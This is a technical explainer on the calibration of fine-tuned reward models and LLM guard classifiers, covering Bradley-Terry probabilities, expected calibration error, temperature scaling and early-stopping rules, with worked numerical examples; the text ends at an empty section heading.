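# Calibration of reward models and safety classifiers after fine-tuning

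## Scores, probabilities and stopping rules

A reward model is a language model adapted to grade answers. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which is higher for answers that people tend to prefer. Developers use these numbers to train a second language model, called the policy, or to choose among its outputs. A safety classifier scores how likely a prompt or an answer is to break a set of safety rules, so that an operator can block the text or send it to a reviewer. Safety classifiers built on language models are called guard models. Developers make reward models and guard models by fine-tuning, which means taking a model that has already learned to predict text and training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples.

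Reward models and safety classifiers produce scores that look like probabilities or can be converted to them with a simple formula. If a guard model gives a score of 0.9 to each of a thousand prompts, a reader would expect about 900 of them to be unsafe. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies in this way. Fine-tuning can make calibration worse, and how much worse depends on the length of training, when it is stopped and the labels. This causes problems when someone relies on the size of the score, either by using it as a reward in training or by comparing it with a cut-off for blocking.

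### How a margin becomes a probability

Reward models learn from pairs. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one, without having to say how good either is. To get from such verdicts to a score for each answer, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one answer beating another is its share of their combined strength. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes the strength of answer A as exp(r(A)), where r(A) is the score, and the chance becomes

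P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, while margins of 1, 2 and 4 give 0.73, 0.88 and 0.98, and a margin of −2 gives 0.12.

Developers build a reward model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that turns the network's final internal state into a single score. In training, the network scores both answers in a pair, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that each pair's effect on the weights is proportional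 to 1 − σ(margin), where the margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.02 at a margin of 4, but it never reaches zero.

σ(margin) can reasonably be read as a frequency. If 80 of 100 annotators pick A over B, the average loss over their verdicts is lowest when σ(margin) is 0.8, which means a margin of 1.39. More generally, only the true probabilities minimise a loss of this type in expectation, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites as a standard result. But a training pair often has only one verdict, and a network that already gets nearly all its training examples right can lower its training loss further just by becoming more confident.

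Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a raw score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. Adding 5 to every score leaves the margins, probabilities and loss unchanged. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated scores converge to the true ones only up to an additive constant. This constant can differ between prompts because the two answers in a pair share a prompt. Doubling every score, however, does change the probabilities, for example from 0.88 to 0.98.

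Some errors come from the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions rather than from training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several limitations, including that the model doesn't allow ties and that it assumes consistent preferences. If A scores 1 point above B and B scores 1 point above C, then A must score 2 points above C. A 1-point margin corresponds to a preference rate of 73%, and a 2-point margin to 88%. If people choose A over B and B over C 73% of the time, but A over C only 75% of the time, no set of scores can fit all three pairs.

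Changes to the training loss can also make the sigmoid of the score difference a less reliable estimate of the preference rate. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted an extra term from the score difference, which was larger when annotators favoured the chosen answer more strongly. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. After training with such a term, the sigmoid of the score difference alone overstates the preference rate. If the term is fixed at 1 and the true rate is 80%, the loss is lowest where this sigmoid gives about 0.90.

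### How a guard model's verdict becomes a probability

Most guard models have no scoring layer. They are ordinary language models that receive the text inside an instruction and write their verdict as a word. Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a logit, an unbounded score, for every token in its vocabulary. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the logits z of the two verdict tokens and ignore the rest:

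p(unsafe) = exp(z(unsafe)) / (exp(z(safe)) + exp(z(unsafe))).

A guard model's probability of "unsafe" is the sigmoid of the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit, so a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Some guards instead use "harmful" and "unharmful" as the verdict words, and others use "yes" and "no". An operator then picks a probability threshold. In *OpenGuardrails* (2025), the system flags everything at or above the threshold.

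Small differences in the calculation change the score. Suppose a guard assigns a probability of 0.30 to "unsafe", 0.60 to "safe" and 0.10 to other tokens. The formula above gives 0.33. The evaluation in *TWGuard* (2026) uses the probability of the token the guard produced, or one minus that probability if the token was "safe", which gives 0.40 here. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a guard that answers "Yes" or "No", and sums the probabilities of all variant spellings of each answer among the most likely tokens.

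*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) reports that the verdict of WildGuard, a widely used open guard model, follows the words "Harmful request:" rather than being the first token generated. Reading the logits at the first position gives a ratio of two tiny numbers, which still falls between 0 and 1 and looks like a probability. The paper's safeguard is to record how much of the total probability falls on the two verdict tokens and to treat anything far from 1 as a formatting failure.

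Some guards write out their reasoning before the verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of such a guard's scores were at 0 or 1. The written reasoning has probably determined the verdict before the guard generates the verdict token, so the token's probability measures how well the verdict fits the reasoning and gives very little information about the prompt.

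Even a correctly interpreted score may not reflect the whole text. Training only requires a function that separates safe examples from unsafe ones, and that function can rely on shortcuts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that when a request was revealed to guard models piece by piece, the phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdict, and the phrase's position determined what the verdict was.

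### Measuring calibration in bins

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p, a share p of the cases scored p turn out positive. No test set has enough cases at exactly 0.83 to check this, so evaluators pool similar scores into bins. Here is an invented guard model with 200 prompts in four bins:

| Score range | Prompts | Average score | Share actually unsafe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
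| 0 to 0.25 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

A reliability diagram plots the fourth column against the third. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. This guard's points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, forming a line flatter than the diagonal. This pattern indicates overconfidence, meaning the scores are more extreme than the observed frequencies. Underconfidence produces a steeper, S-shaped curve.

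The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap in the diagram, with each bin weighted by its number of cases. For the table, it is (100 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.10 + 60 × 0.15) / 200 = 0.085, which papers often write as 8.5%.

A safety classifier's ECE can depend on which probability is used to bin the prompts. The table bins by the probability of "unsafe" and compares it with the share of prompts that are unsafe. Guo and colleagues bin by the probability of whichever class the model picked and compare it with the share of picks that were right. Suppose a guard gives a probability of "unsafe" of 0.9 to 100 prompts, of which 80 are unsafe, and 0.1 to another 100, of which none are. With the table's method, both groups are off by 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1. With Guo and colleagues' method, all 200 prompts fall in one bin at 0.9 and the guard is right on 180 of them, so the two errors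 cancel and the ECE is zero. An operator who blocks prompts based on the probability of "unsafe" would want to know about those errors.

### Why pairs go in twice

Preference data sets store the chosen answer in one column and the rejected answer in another, so the chosen column always holds the winner. The obvious test of a reward model compares σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) for each row with how often the chosen answer won. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, note that only a perfect predictor that always gives extreme probabilities can reach zero error on this test.

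Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to the higher-scoring answer in each of 100 pairs, and annotators agree with it on 80 of them. The model is perfectly calibrated on these pairs. The naive test uses the probability of the answer annotators preferred, so the outcome is 1 in every row. That probability is 0.8 in 80 rows and 0.2 in the other 20, so the gaps are 0.2 and 0.8, and the ECE is 0.32.

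To fix this, Shen and colleagues enter each pair in both orders, with outcome 1 when the chosen answer comes first and outcome 0 when the rejected answer does. This gives 200 rows. The bin at 0.8 holds 80 ones and 20 zeros, the bin at 0.2 holds 20 ones and 80 zeros, and the ECE is correctly zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, uses the same procedure. An older method keeps one row per pair and uses the larger of the two probabilities as the model's confidence. It gives the same overall ECE but shows only the half of the diagram from 0.5 upwards.

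The doubling adds no evidence because each extra row mirrors an existing one. The sample size is still the number of pairs. The doubling also makes the middle bin's gap exactly zero when the number of bins is odd, however well or badly calibrated the model is there, because that bin straddles 0.5 and contains both copies of each of its pairs.

### What is wrong with ECE

Most papers use 15 bins of equal width, and the result depends on that choice. Chance also inflates ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 200 test cases spread evenly over 15 bins. Each bin holds about 13 cases, so the observed share in a bin will differ from the true share by several percentage points by chance. These differences don't cancel, because ECE takes absolute values. The expected ECE is therefore about 0.09, even though the true calibration error is zero. With 10,000 cases it is still about 0.01. Roelofs,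 Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, ran a million simulations of this kind, with scores modelled on those of a real image classifier, and found that the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models.

Wide bins cause the opposite error, an underestimate. If half the cases in a bin have a score of 0.82 and a true rate of 0.92, and the other half have a score of 0.98 and a true rate of 0.88, the average score and the average true rate are both 0.90. The measured gap is therefore zero, though every score is off by 0.10. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports such underestimates with 15 bins on real data. More bins help only if there are enough cases to fill them. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an optimal number of bins that grows with the cube root of the test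 set's size, so doubling the number of bins requires eight times as much data.

These flaws can lead to the wrong choice of correction method. Roelofs and colleagues compared three correction methods on ten image classifiers. Choosing by standard ECE gave the best method for three of the classifiers, and choosing by their own estimator gave it for seven. They recommend bins with equal numbers of cases over bins of equal width. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) avoid bins. They fit a correction to the scores on part of the data and measure how much it improves predictions on the rest. On average their estimate does not exceed the true error, so it is a useful check on binned ECE, which tends to be too high. Nearly all published results on reward models and guards use binned ECE, and a difference of a point or two on a few hundred cases deserves little trust.

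### Good order, bad probabilities

ECE does not measure whether a model can tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose a reward model's margin on every pair is 1.39 or −1.39, so that it always gives one of the answers a probability of 0.8, and annotators prefer that answer 80% of the time. Tripling all the scores changes neither the order of the answers nor the model's accuracy, and the highest-scoring of several answers stays the same. But the model now gives a probability of 0.985 to answers that annotators still prefer 80% of the time, so its ECE rises from zero to 0.185.

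A model that gives 0.5 to every pair has an ECE of zero, as Shen and colleagues observe of any predictor that always gives the average label, but it is useless because it doesn't distinguish better responses from worse ones. A low ECE is therefore informative only alongside a measure of ranking, such as accuracy on pairs or, for a guard, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one.

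Tripled scores are easy to repair, and the standard method is temperature scaling. After training, the developer freezes the network and uses held-out labelled examples to find the temperature T that gives the lowest loss when every logit is divided by T. For a reward model, this means dividing every score, and so every margin, by T. At a temperature of 2, a margin of 2 gives a probability of σ(1) = 0.73 instead of σ(2) = 0.88. Temperatures above 1 make probabilities less extreme, and temperatures below 1 do the opposite. The search takes a fraction of a second. In Guo and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, temperature scaling beat more flexible methods and reduced one network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

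Platt scaling, an older method, fits both a scale a and a shift b, giving the probability σ(az + b). The shift is useful for safety classifiers, which may be biased towards one verdict overall. For preference pairs, b must be zero; otherwise the probabilities of "A beats B" and "B beats A" would not sum to 1.

Temperature scaling preserves the order of cases and, as *UniGuard* (2026) notes in applying it to guards, the predicted class. The predicted class is only guaranteed to stay the same at a cut-off of 0.5. If an operator blocks at 0.8, a prompt whose score drops from 0.88 to 0.73 after scaling will no longer be blocked. The method also needs access to logits, and it assumes that the examples used to fit the temperature T resemble the ones the model will later receive.

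### Deciding when to stop

During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and test them on a validation set of labelled examples kept out of training. They measure the validation loss, which is the average loss on those examples, or the validation accuracy, which for a reward model is the share of pairs where the chosen answer gets the higher score. The stopping rule is the criterion that ends training or picks the checkpoint to keep. It can be as simple as a fixed training length. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training for one epoch, or one pass through the training data, as the most common practice for reward models. The aim is to avoid overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones.

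Selecting a checkpoint by validation loss can give a different result from selecting by validation accuracy. Suppose an early checkpoint ranks 70 of 100 validation pairs correctly and always assigns a probability of 0.75 to the answer it prefers. A later one ranks 80 correctly but always assigns 0.95. The validation loss is 0.62 for the early checkpoint and 0.64 for the later one, because the loss heavily penalises the later one's 20 confident mistakes. Selecting by loss therefore keeps the early checkpoint, which has an ECE of 0.05, while selecting by accuracy keeps the later one, which has an ECE of 0.15.

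Guo and colleagues tracked an image classifier during training and found that its loss on test images rose while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

Which checkpoint is better depends on whether the developer applies temperature scaling. Fitting a temperature to each lowers the early checkpoint's loss to 0.61 and the late one's to 0.50. The refinement error, the loss that remains after a perfect correction, depends on how well the scores separate good from bad. A developer who plans to rescale has a reason to keep the late checkpoint, but the early one may be better if raw scores go straight into training or a filter.

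### Three meanings of "reward calibration"

Papers use the phrase "reward calibration" for three different properties. One is the property described so far, which *RewardUQ* measures, that σ(margin) matches the rate at which people prefer one answer to the other.

Another assumption is that scores are comparable across prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't ensure this, because it never compares answers to different prompts. A model can have perfect preference probabilities even if all its scores on coding questions are 5 points higher than its scores on poems. Fixing this requires shifting the scores, either separately for each prompt or relative to a reference answer. The shift doesn't change the margins between answers to the same prompt, so the ECE stays the same.

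Calibration can also mean removing a bias, usually the tendency to give longer answers higher scores. If annotators favour long answers, a model has to share that bias to predict their choices accurately. Removing it makes the predictions agree less with observed preference rates, even if training on the corrected scores produces a better policy. In the sections below, calibration means agreement between probabilities and observed rates unless the text names another sense.

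## Theory: why calibration and ranking ability peak at different points in training

The later of the two checkpoints above ranked more pairs correctly but had the higher validation loss. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can happen in ordinary training. It splits the validation loss into one part for calibration and another for how well the scores separate the classes, and finds that the two parts often reach their lowest points at different times. The checkpoint with the lowest total loss then has neither the best calibration nor the best class separation.

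### Splitting the loss

Take all the cases to which a model gives some score s, and let C be the share of them that turn out positive. The best possible recalibration replaces every s with its C. The refinement error is the loss that remains after this replacement, and the calibration error is the loss that the replacement removes:

loss = calibration error + refinement error.

Reward models and most classifiers train on cross-entropy loss. Under this loss, a group of cases with score s contributes C log(C/s) + (1 − C) log((1 − C)/(1 − s)) to the calibration error and −C log C − (1 − C) log(1 − C) to the refinement error. The late checkpoint in the example, with s = 0.95 and C = 0.80, has a loss of 0.64, of which 0.14 is calibration error and 0.50 is refinement error. The early checkpoint has a loss of 0.62, of which 0.01 is calibration error and 0.61 is refinement error. These calibration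 errors are in units of loss, so they are not comparable with an ECE.

Statisticians have used this decomposition for decades. Berta and colleagues add a proof that refinement error equals the lowest loss that any function of the scores can reach, so developers can estimate both parts by fitting a correction, as in the bin-free method described earlier.

A correction can't reduce the refinement error, because its only input is the score. If a guard model gives a harmless chemistry question and a request for a nerve agent the same score of 0.7, they will still share a score after the correction. A correction can increase the refinement error by merging scores that used to differ. Temperature scaling never merges scores, so any reduction it brings in the expected loss comes from calibration alone, as *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026)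 explains.

Refinement is close to ranking ability but not identical. A model that always scored the worse answer higher would have a refinement error of zero, since a correction could reverse its scores. Among models that mostly rank correctly, those with lower refinement error generally rank better. Refinement error also reflects differences that accuracy does not, such as whether a model's mistakes occur mostly among its less certain scores.

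### Why the logits keep growing

Suppose a classifier gets every training example right, each by a logit of 3. Its training loss is 0.049. Doubling all the weights in its last layer doubles the logits and cuts the loss to 0.002, but doesn't make the classifier any better at telling positive cases from negative ones. Now suppose it gets 10% of new cases wrong and the rest right, all by a logit of 3. Doubling the logits raises the loss on these cases from 0.35 to 0.60, because each mistake now has a loss of about 6 instead of 3.

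Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* how gradient descent trains a linear classifier when some set of weights can get every training example right. After t steps, the weights approach log t times a fixed direction, the one that keeps the closest training examples as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. The training loss shrinks like 1/t, but the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/log t, so the classifier's decisions can keep improving long after the training loss is close to zero. If the final direction gets even one validation example wrong, the validation loss eventually grows at least as fast as log t.

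Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on small photographs without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the size of the last layer's weights doubled from 13.6 to 27.5. The validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The error had already reached 9.1% by epoch 400. They concluded that developers should use validation error, not validation loss, to decide when to stop training.

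Overconfidence can start before a model fits all its training examples. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) proves that unregularised logistic regression is overconfident at every probability between 0.5 and 1, even when the true relationship is exactly logistic. The calibration error grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of dimensions to training examples.

More training does not always improve ranking. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained on noisy labels with more parameters than examples. If training stops at the right moment, the model's probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow, whereas training to convergence makes the loss unbounded and leaves a calibration error that does not go away. In a simulation with 2,000 dimensions and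 1,000 examples, the error rate also rose late in training. For a broad class of these problems, a model that fits every label needs exponentially many examples to reach a low error rate, while a model stopped early needs only polynomially many. The right stopping point in the proof depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem shows that a good checkpoint exists but not how to find it.

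### Two overlapping bell curves

Berta and colleagues use a simple model in which both errors have exact formulas. Suppose half of the prompts that reach a guard model are unsafe. Within each group, the logits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4, and the mean is 4 for unsafe prompts and −4 for safe ones.

The paper calls the distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, the model's expertise. Here it is 8/4 = 2. An unsafe prompt is on the wrong side of zero if its logit is more than one standard deviation below its centre, which gives an error rate of 15.9%. A random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one 92% of the time. Rescaling the weights changes neither figure, because it multiplies the distance and the standard deviation by the same factor.

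The standard deviation itself measures how confident the model is. For a linear classifier it is the norm of the weights, adjusted for the spread of the features. The model is calibrated exactly when this norm equals the expertise, and here it is 4 when it should be 2. To see why, compare the two bell curves at a logit z. The ratio of their heights is

exp(((z + 4)² − (z − 4)²) / 32) = exp(z/2),

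so the true log-odds are z/2. A prompt with a logit of 4 gets a stated probability of 0.98, while the true probability is 0.88. Multiplying the weights by one half moves the centres to 2 and −2 and the standard deviation to 2. The calibration error is then zero, and every prompt keeps its place in the ranking. By the paper's formulas, the loss falls from 0.432 to 0.356, so the calibration error was 0.076. At a norm of 8 the loss would be 0.72, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving every prompt a probability of 0.5, and the error rate would still be 15.9%.

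Now suppose that this overconfident model is a late checkpoint, and that an earlier one had a slightly lower expertise but was perfectly calibrated:

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 1.8 | 2 |
| Weight norm | 1.8 | 4 |
| Error rate | 18.4% | 15.9% |
| Refinement error | 0.402 | 0.356 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.076 |
| Loss | 0.402 | 0.432 |

Stopping training at the lowest validation loss selects an early checkpoint. A later checkpoint is better at distinguishing safe from unsafe content, and dividing its logits by a single constant (temperature scaling) corrects its probabilities.

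The two-curve model does not imply that training must produce such a gap. To address this, the paper uses logistic regression on normally distributed features and varies the strength of a penalty on large weights instead of the length of training, with a weak penalty standing in for long training. This substitution is reasonable but loose, because Wu and colleagues prove that, for smooth convex problems, the weights along the training path and the penalty path can differ in size by a factor of up to about 3.4 and in direction by up to 45 degrees.

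Choosing the penalty by refinement error and then rescaling gave a loss 2% lower than choosing it by total loss when there were half as many features as examples and the best possible error rate was 10%. In other settings the loss was up to 25% lower. Whether calibration error or refinement error reaches its minimum first depends on the features. If most features are about equally informative, calibration is best at a stronger penalty, which corresponds to stopping earlier. Image classifiers showed the same order. If a few informative features are mixed with many nearly useless ones, refinement error reaches its minimum first. Longer training therefore doesn't always improve ranking and worsen calibration, although that is the more familiar case.

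### When one temperature is enough

In the two-curve model, a single temperature removes all of the calibration error. This depends on four assumptions: the logits in each class are normally distributed, the two classes have the same spread, their centres are equally far from zero, and the classes are equally common.

If the centres are off-zero or one class is more common, the correction also needs an intercept, as in Platt scaling. For example, the rescaled guard model above is calibrated when half of the prompts are unsafe. If only 10% are unsafe, the true log-odds fall by log 9, or 2.2, at every score, so a prompt with a logit of 2 has a 45% chance of being unsafe instead of 88%. Dividing logits by a temperature can't produce this shift because a logit of zero stays at zero.

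Unequal spreads are harder to correct. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that the right correction then includes the square of the logit. Suppose that safe and unsafe prompts are equally common, and that safe prompts have normally distributed logits with mean −2 and standard deviation 2, while unsafe prompts have mean 2 and standard deviation 4. A prompt with a logit of −10 is then 94% likely to be unsafe, because the wider distribution has the higher density at both extremes. A quadratic correction can express this, but only by changing the order of the prompts.

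Extra parameters seem to help in practice. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. On two-class tasks, the best methods on average were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on logits and the related beta calibration, all of which can adjust more than the temperature. On older types of tabular model, though, no method consistently beat leaving the scores uncorrected. The benchmark includes no language models.

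A more serious objection concerns models that have fitted noisy labels exactly. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) considers classes that overlap, so that the same input could belong to either of two. A model that fits every training label is confident near each training point, including points in the overlap, where the two classes are equally likely. Lowering its confidence there with a temperature also lowers it where high confidence is correct. The paper proves that with many classes, such a model is about as bad as guessing even when the temperature is chosen using the true probabilities.

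This result only partly applies to reward models and guards. The proof needs a large number of classes, and both kinds of model choose between two. It also measures error against the true probability for each individual input, which is stricter than calibration: a model that gives the same score to clear and unclear cases can be calibrated on average and still fail this test. The paper's two-class experiment doesn't establish the result for two classes either. With heavily overlapping classes, it reports losses of 3.7 and 4.3 after temperature scaling, but a very high temperature would have brought the loss down to about 0.69, so the fitting procedure can't have found the best temperature. Part of the objection still matters, because fitting noisy labels can blur the difference between clear and unclear cases. This adds refinement error, which no later correction can repair.

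### Three ways to choose a checkpoint

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss treats calibration error and poor class separation alike, although recalibrating the model afterwards can fix only the calibration error. Training can therefore stop because calibration error is rising, even though the model is still getting better at separating the classes.

Choosing a checkpoint by accuracy ignores the scale of the scores, which is an advantage here. But accuracy is a crude measure, because it counts a mistake by a margin of 0.1 as much as one by a margin of 10. It is also noisy. With 500 validation pairs and a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, so the best of twenty similar checkpoints may have scored highest by chance.

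The third rule, which *Rethinking Early Stopping* recommends for neural networks, is to fit a temperature at every checkpoint and keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss after scaling. This loss estimates the refinement error. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) had already recommended tracking this loss, because corrections applied after training reversed which models performed better in its experiments. The decomposition explains why that advice works.

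The extra computation is small. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the loss is a convex function of 1/T, so a simple search finds the minimum. The early-stopping paper uses 30 steps of bisection. But if the model makes no mistakes on the validation set, which can happen by chance when the set is small, the loss keeps falling as the temperature goes to zero, and minimizing it makes the model as confident as possible. To prevent this, Mattei and Loureiro suggest not allowing temperatures below 1. The early-stopping paper instead mixes a small amount of the uniform prediction into the temperature-scaled one, with a weight of 1/(N + 1) for N validation examples.

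### Tests on images and tables

Berta and colleagues tested the rules on two image networks, ResNet-18 and WideResNet, and three data sets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains pictures of house numbers. They held out 10% of the training images for validation, trained for 300 epochs and repeated each combination ten times. The table shows the average test loss, with temperature scaling applied to the chosen checkpoint in every column:

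| Network and data | Lowest loss | Highest accuracy | Lowest loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

The third rule reduced test loss by 0 to 4% compared with stopping at the lowest loss. The 95% confidence intervals of these two rules are clearly separate only on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 hardly changed (ResNet-18 went from 73.2% to 73.0%), so the lower loss there came from more informative scores rather than more correct answers. On CIFAR-10, however, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1%.

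These effects are modest and depend on the training recipe. According to the paper, the learning-rate schedule and the strength of regularisation affect how calibration develops. The figure that illustrates its argument shows the two errors drifting far apart, but weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) was switched off for that figure to make the effect stronger.

The tabular tests cover 196 data sets with between 1,000 and 100,000 examples each. They use boosted decision trees (XGBoost), a plain neural network and a more refined one called RealMLP. Each data set has five random splits into 64% training, 16% validation and 20% test data, with 30 random hyperparameter settings per split. Each rule selected both the hyperparameters and the checkpoint, so the results don't isolate the effect of stopping time.

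On the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 examples, the third rule usually gave a lower test loss than stopping on validation loss. The advantage appeared at around that size, which leaves about 1,600 examples for validation. On smaller data sets the results were noisy and showed no clear winner. On larger ones, the largest harm from switching to the third rule was much smaller than the largest benefit. Choosing by accuracy often gave a poor loss even after temperature scaling. The third rule also often gave better accuracy than stopping on loss, and sometimes better accuracy than selecting for accuracy directly.

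The stopping times fit the theory. On average, validation loss reached its minimum first, the loss after scaling reached its minimum later, and accuracy peaked late.

### Applying the argument to preference pairs

Berta and colleagues mention fine-tuning large pretrained models as a promising use of their rule, but they did not test it on reward models or safety classifiers. The rest of this section is inference from their argument.

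The Bradley-Terry loss is a logistic loss on the margin. If a developer trains only the scoring layer of a reward model, the margin is a weighted sum of the differences between the network's internal states for the two answers. This is the linear problem that Soudry and colleagues analyse, with no intercept and every label positive. So if the training pairs are separable, the margins will grow without limit. When the whole network trains, the internal states change too, so the theorem is only a guide. The optimiser also matters, because in their experiments the popular optimiser Adam converged to a different weight direction from plain gradient descent.

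Swapping the answers in a pair makes temperature scaling a better fit for reward models than for guards. Let f(m) be the density of the margin between the chosen and the rejected answer. If every pair goes in twice, once in each order, the rows with outcome 1 have density f(m) and the rows with outcome 0 have density f(−m). The true log-odds at margin m are

log f(m) − log f(−m).

Replacing m with −m reverses the sign of this expression, so it has no intercept or squared term. The two classes automatically have the same size and spread, so normality is the only one of the four assumptions above that we still need. If the margins are normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, the log-odds are 2μm/s², and the right temperature is s²/(2μ).

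Suppose a reward model ranks 75% of validation pairs correctly, with an average margin of 2 in favour of the chosen answer. If the margins are normally distributed, their standard deviation is 2.97 and a temperature of 2.2 calibrates the model. A margin of 4 then corresponds to a preference rate of 86%, rather than the 98% implied by the unscaled margin. A calibrated model with the same accuracy would have an average margin of 0.91. Real margins may not be normally distributed. For example, if a reward model is confidently wrong about one type of answer, the actual preference rate levels off at large margins, and no single temperature is right for every margin.

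Guard models have no such symmetry. Unsafe prompts may be rare, and their scores may be more spread out than those of safe prompts, so a guard model is more likely to need an intercept or a quadratic term.

The labels are another reason to expect overconfident reward models. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that a single verdict per pair sets the target probability to 1, which only an infinite margin can reach. This does little harm as long as the model can't tell similar pairs apart. If 80% of people would prefer the answer with a clear example, about a fifth of such pairs will have the opposite verdict, and these bring the shared margin back towards 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 80%. A network large enough to memorise each pair can instead fit both the majority and the minority verdicts by increasing every margin in the direction of its label. Fitting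 the minority verdicts may also damage its ranking.

Memorisation requires repetition, and in the first epoch the model sees each pair for the first time, so it learns from its errors on unseen data. By this reasoning, the common practice of training reward models for one epoch already works as a form of early stopping, and overconfidence should grow mainly from the second epoch on.

Averaged labels would give each pair a finite target. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes estimating the preference rate p of a pair as the average of several binary verdicts. The loss becomes

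−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m),

and its slope with respect to the margin is σ(m) − p. The slope turns positive once σ(m) exceeds p, so even a network that memorises the pair has no reason to go further. The averaging itself isn't essential. Keeping the verdicts as separate rows gives the same average loss, so the benefit comes from asking several people about the same pair.

Having a handful of annotators label each pair only partly solves the problem. If 80% of people prefer answer A, five annotators will all choose A for 33% of such pairs, and the target for those pairs is again an infinite margin. With ten annotators, this still happens for 11% of pairs. Developers can get soft labels more cheaply from a language model that scores the answers, but a network that fits those labels closely will copy any miscalibration in them.

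## Training runs that vary the epochs, the stopping rule or the labels

Much of the interest in how calibration changes during training goes back to the image classifier described earlier, a 110-layer network that Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 in 2017. They cut the learning rate (the size of each weight update) to a tenth at epoch 250 and again at epoch 375. Test loss and test error both fell sharply at epoch 250. After that, the loss rose while the error fell further.

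Guo and colleagues also varied the network and the training recipe. Making networks deeper or wider raised ECE, even where it reduced errors. Stronger weight decay lowered ECE, and kept lowering it well past the strength that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tunes weight decay for accuracy will tend to choose a weaker setting than the best-calibrated one. They said they could not claim that any of these relationships was causal.

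The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns against reading too much into the best-known comparison in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), in which an old 5-layer network was well calibrated and a 110-layer one was not. ResNet-50, from the same family as the 110-layer network, usually does well on calibration benchmarks, and training practice has improved a lot since 2017. The 2017 paper's timing result matters more for fine-tuning than its comparison of architectures, because it concerns a single network at different points in its training.

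### What each validation criterion costs in accuracy

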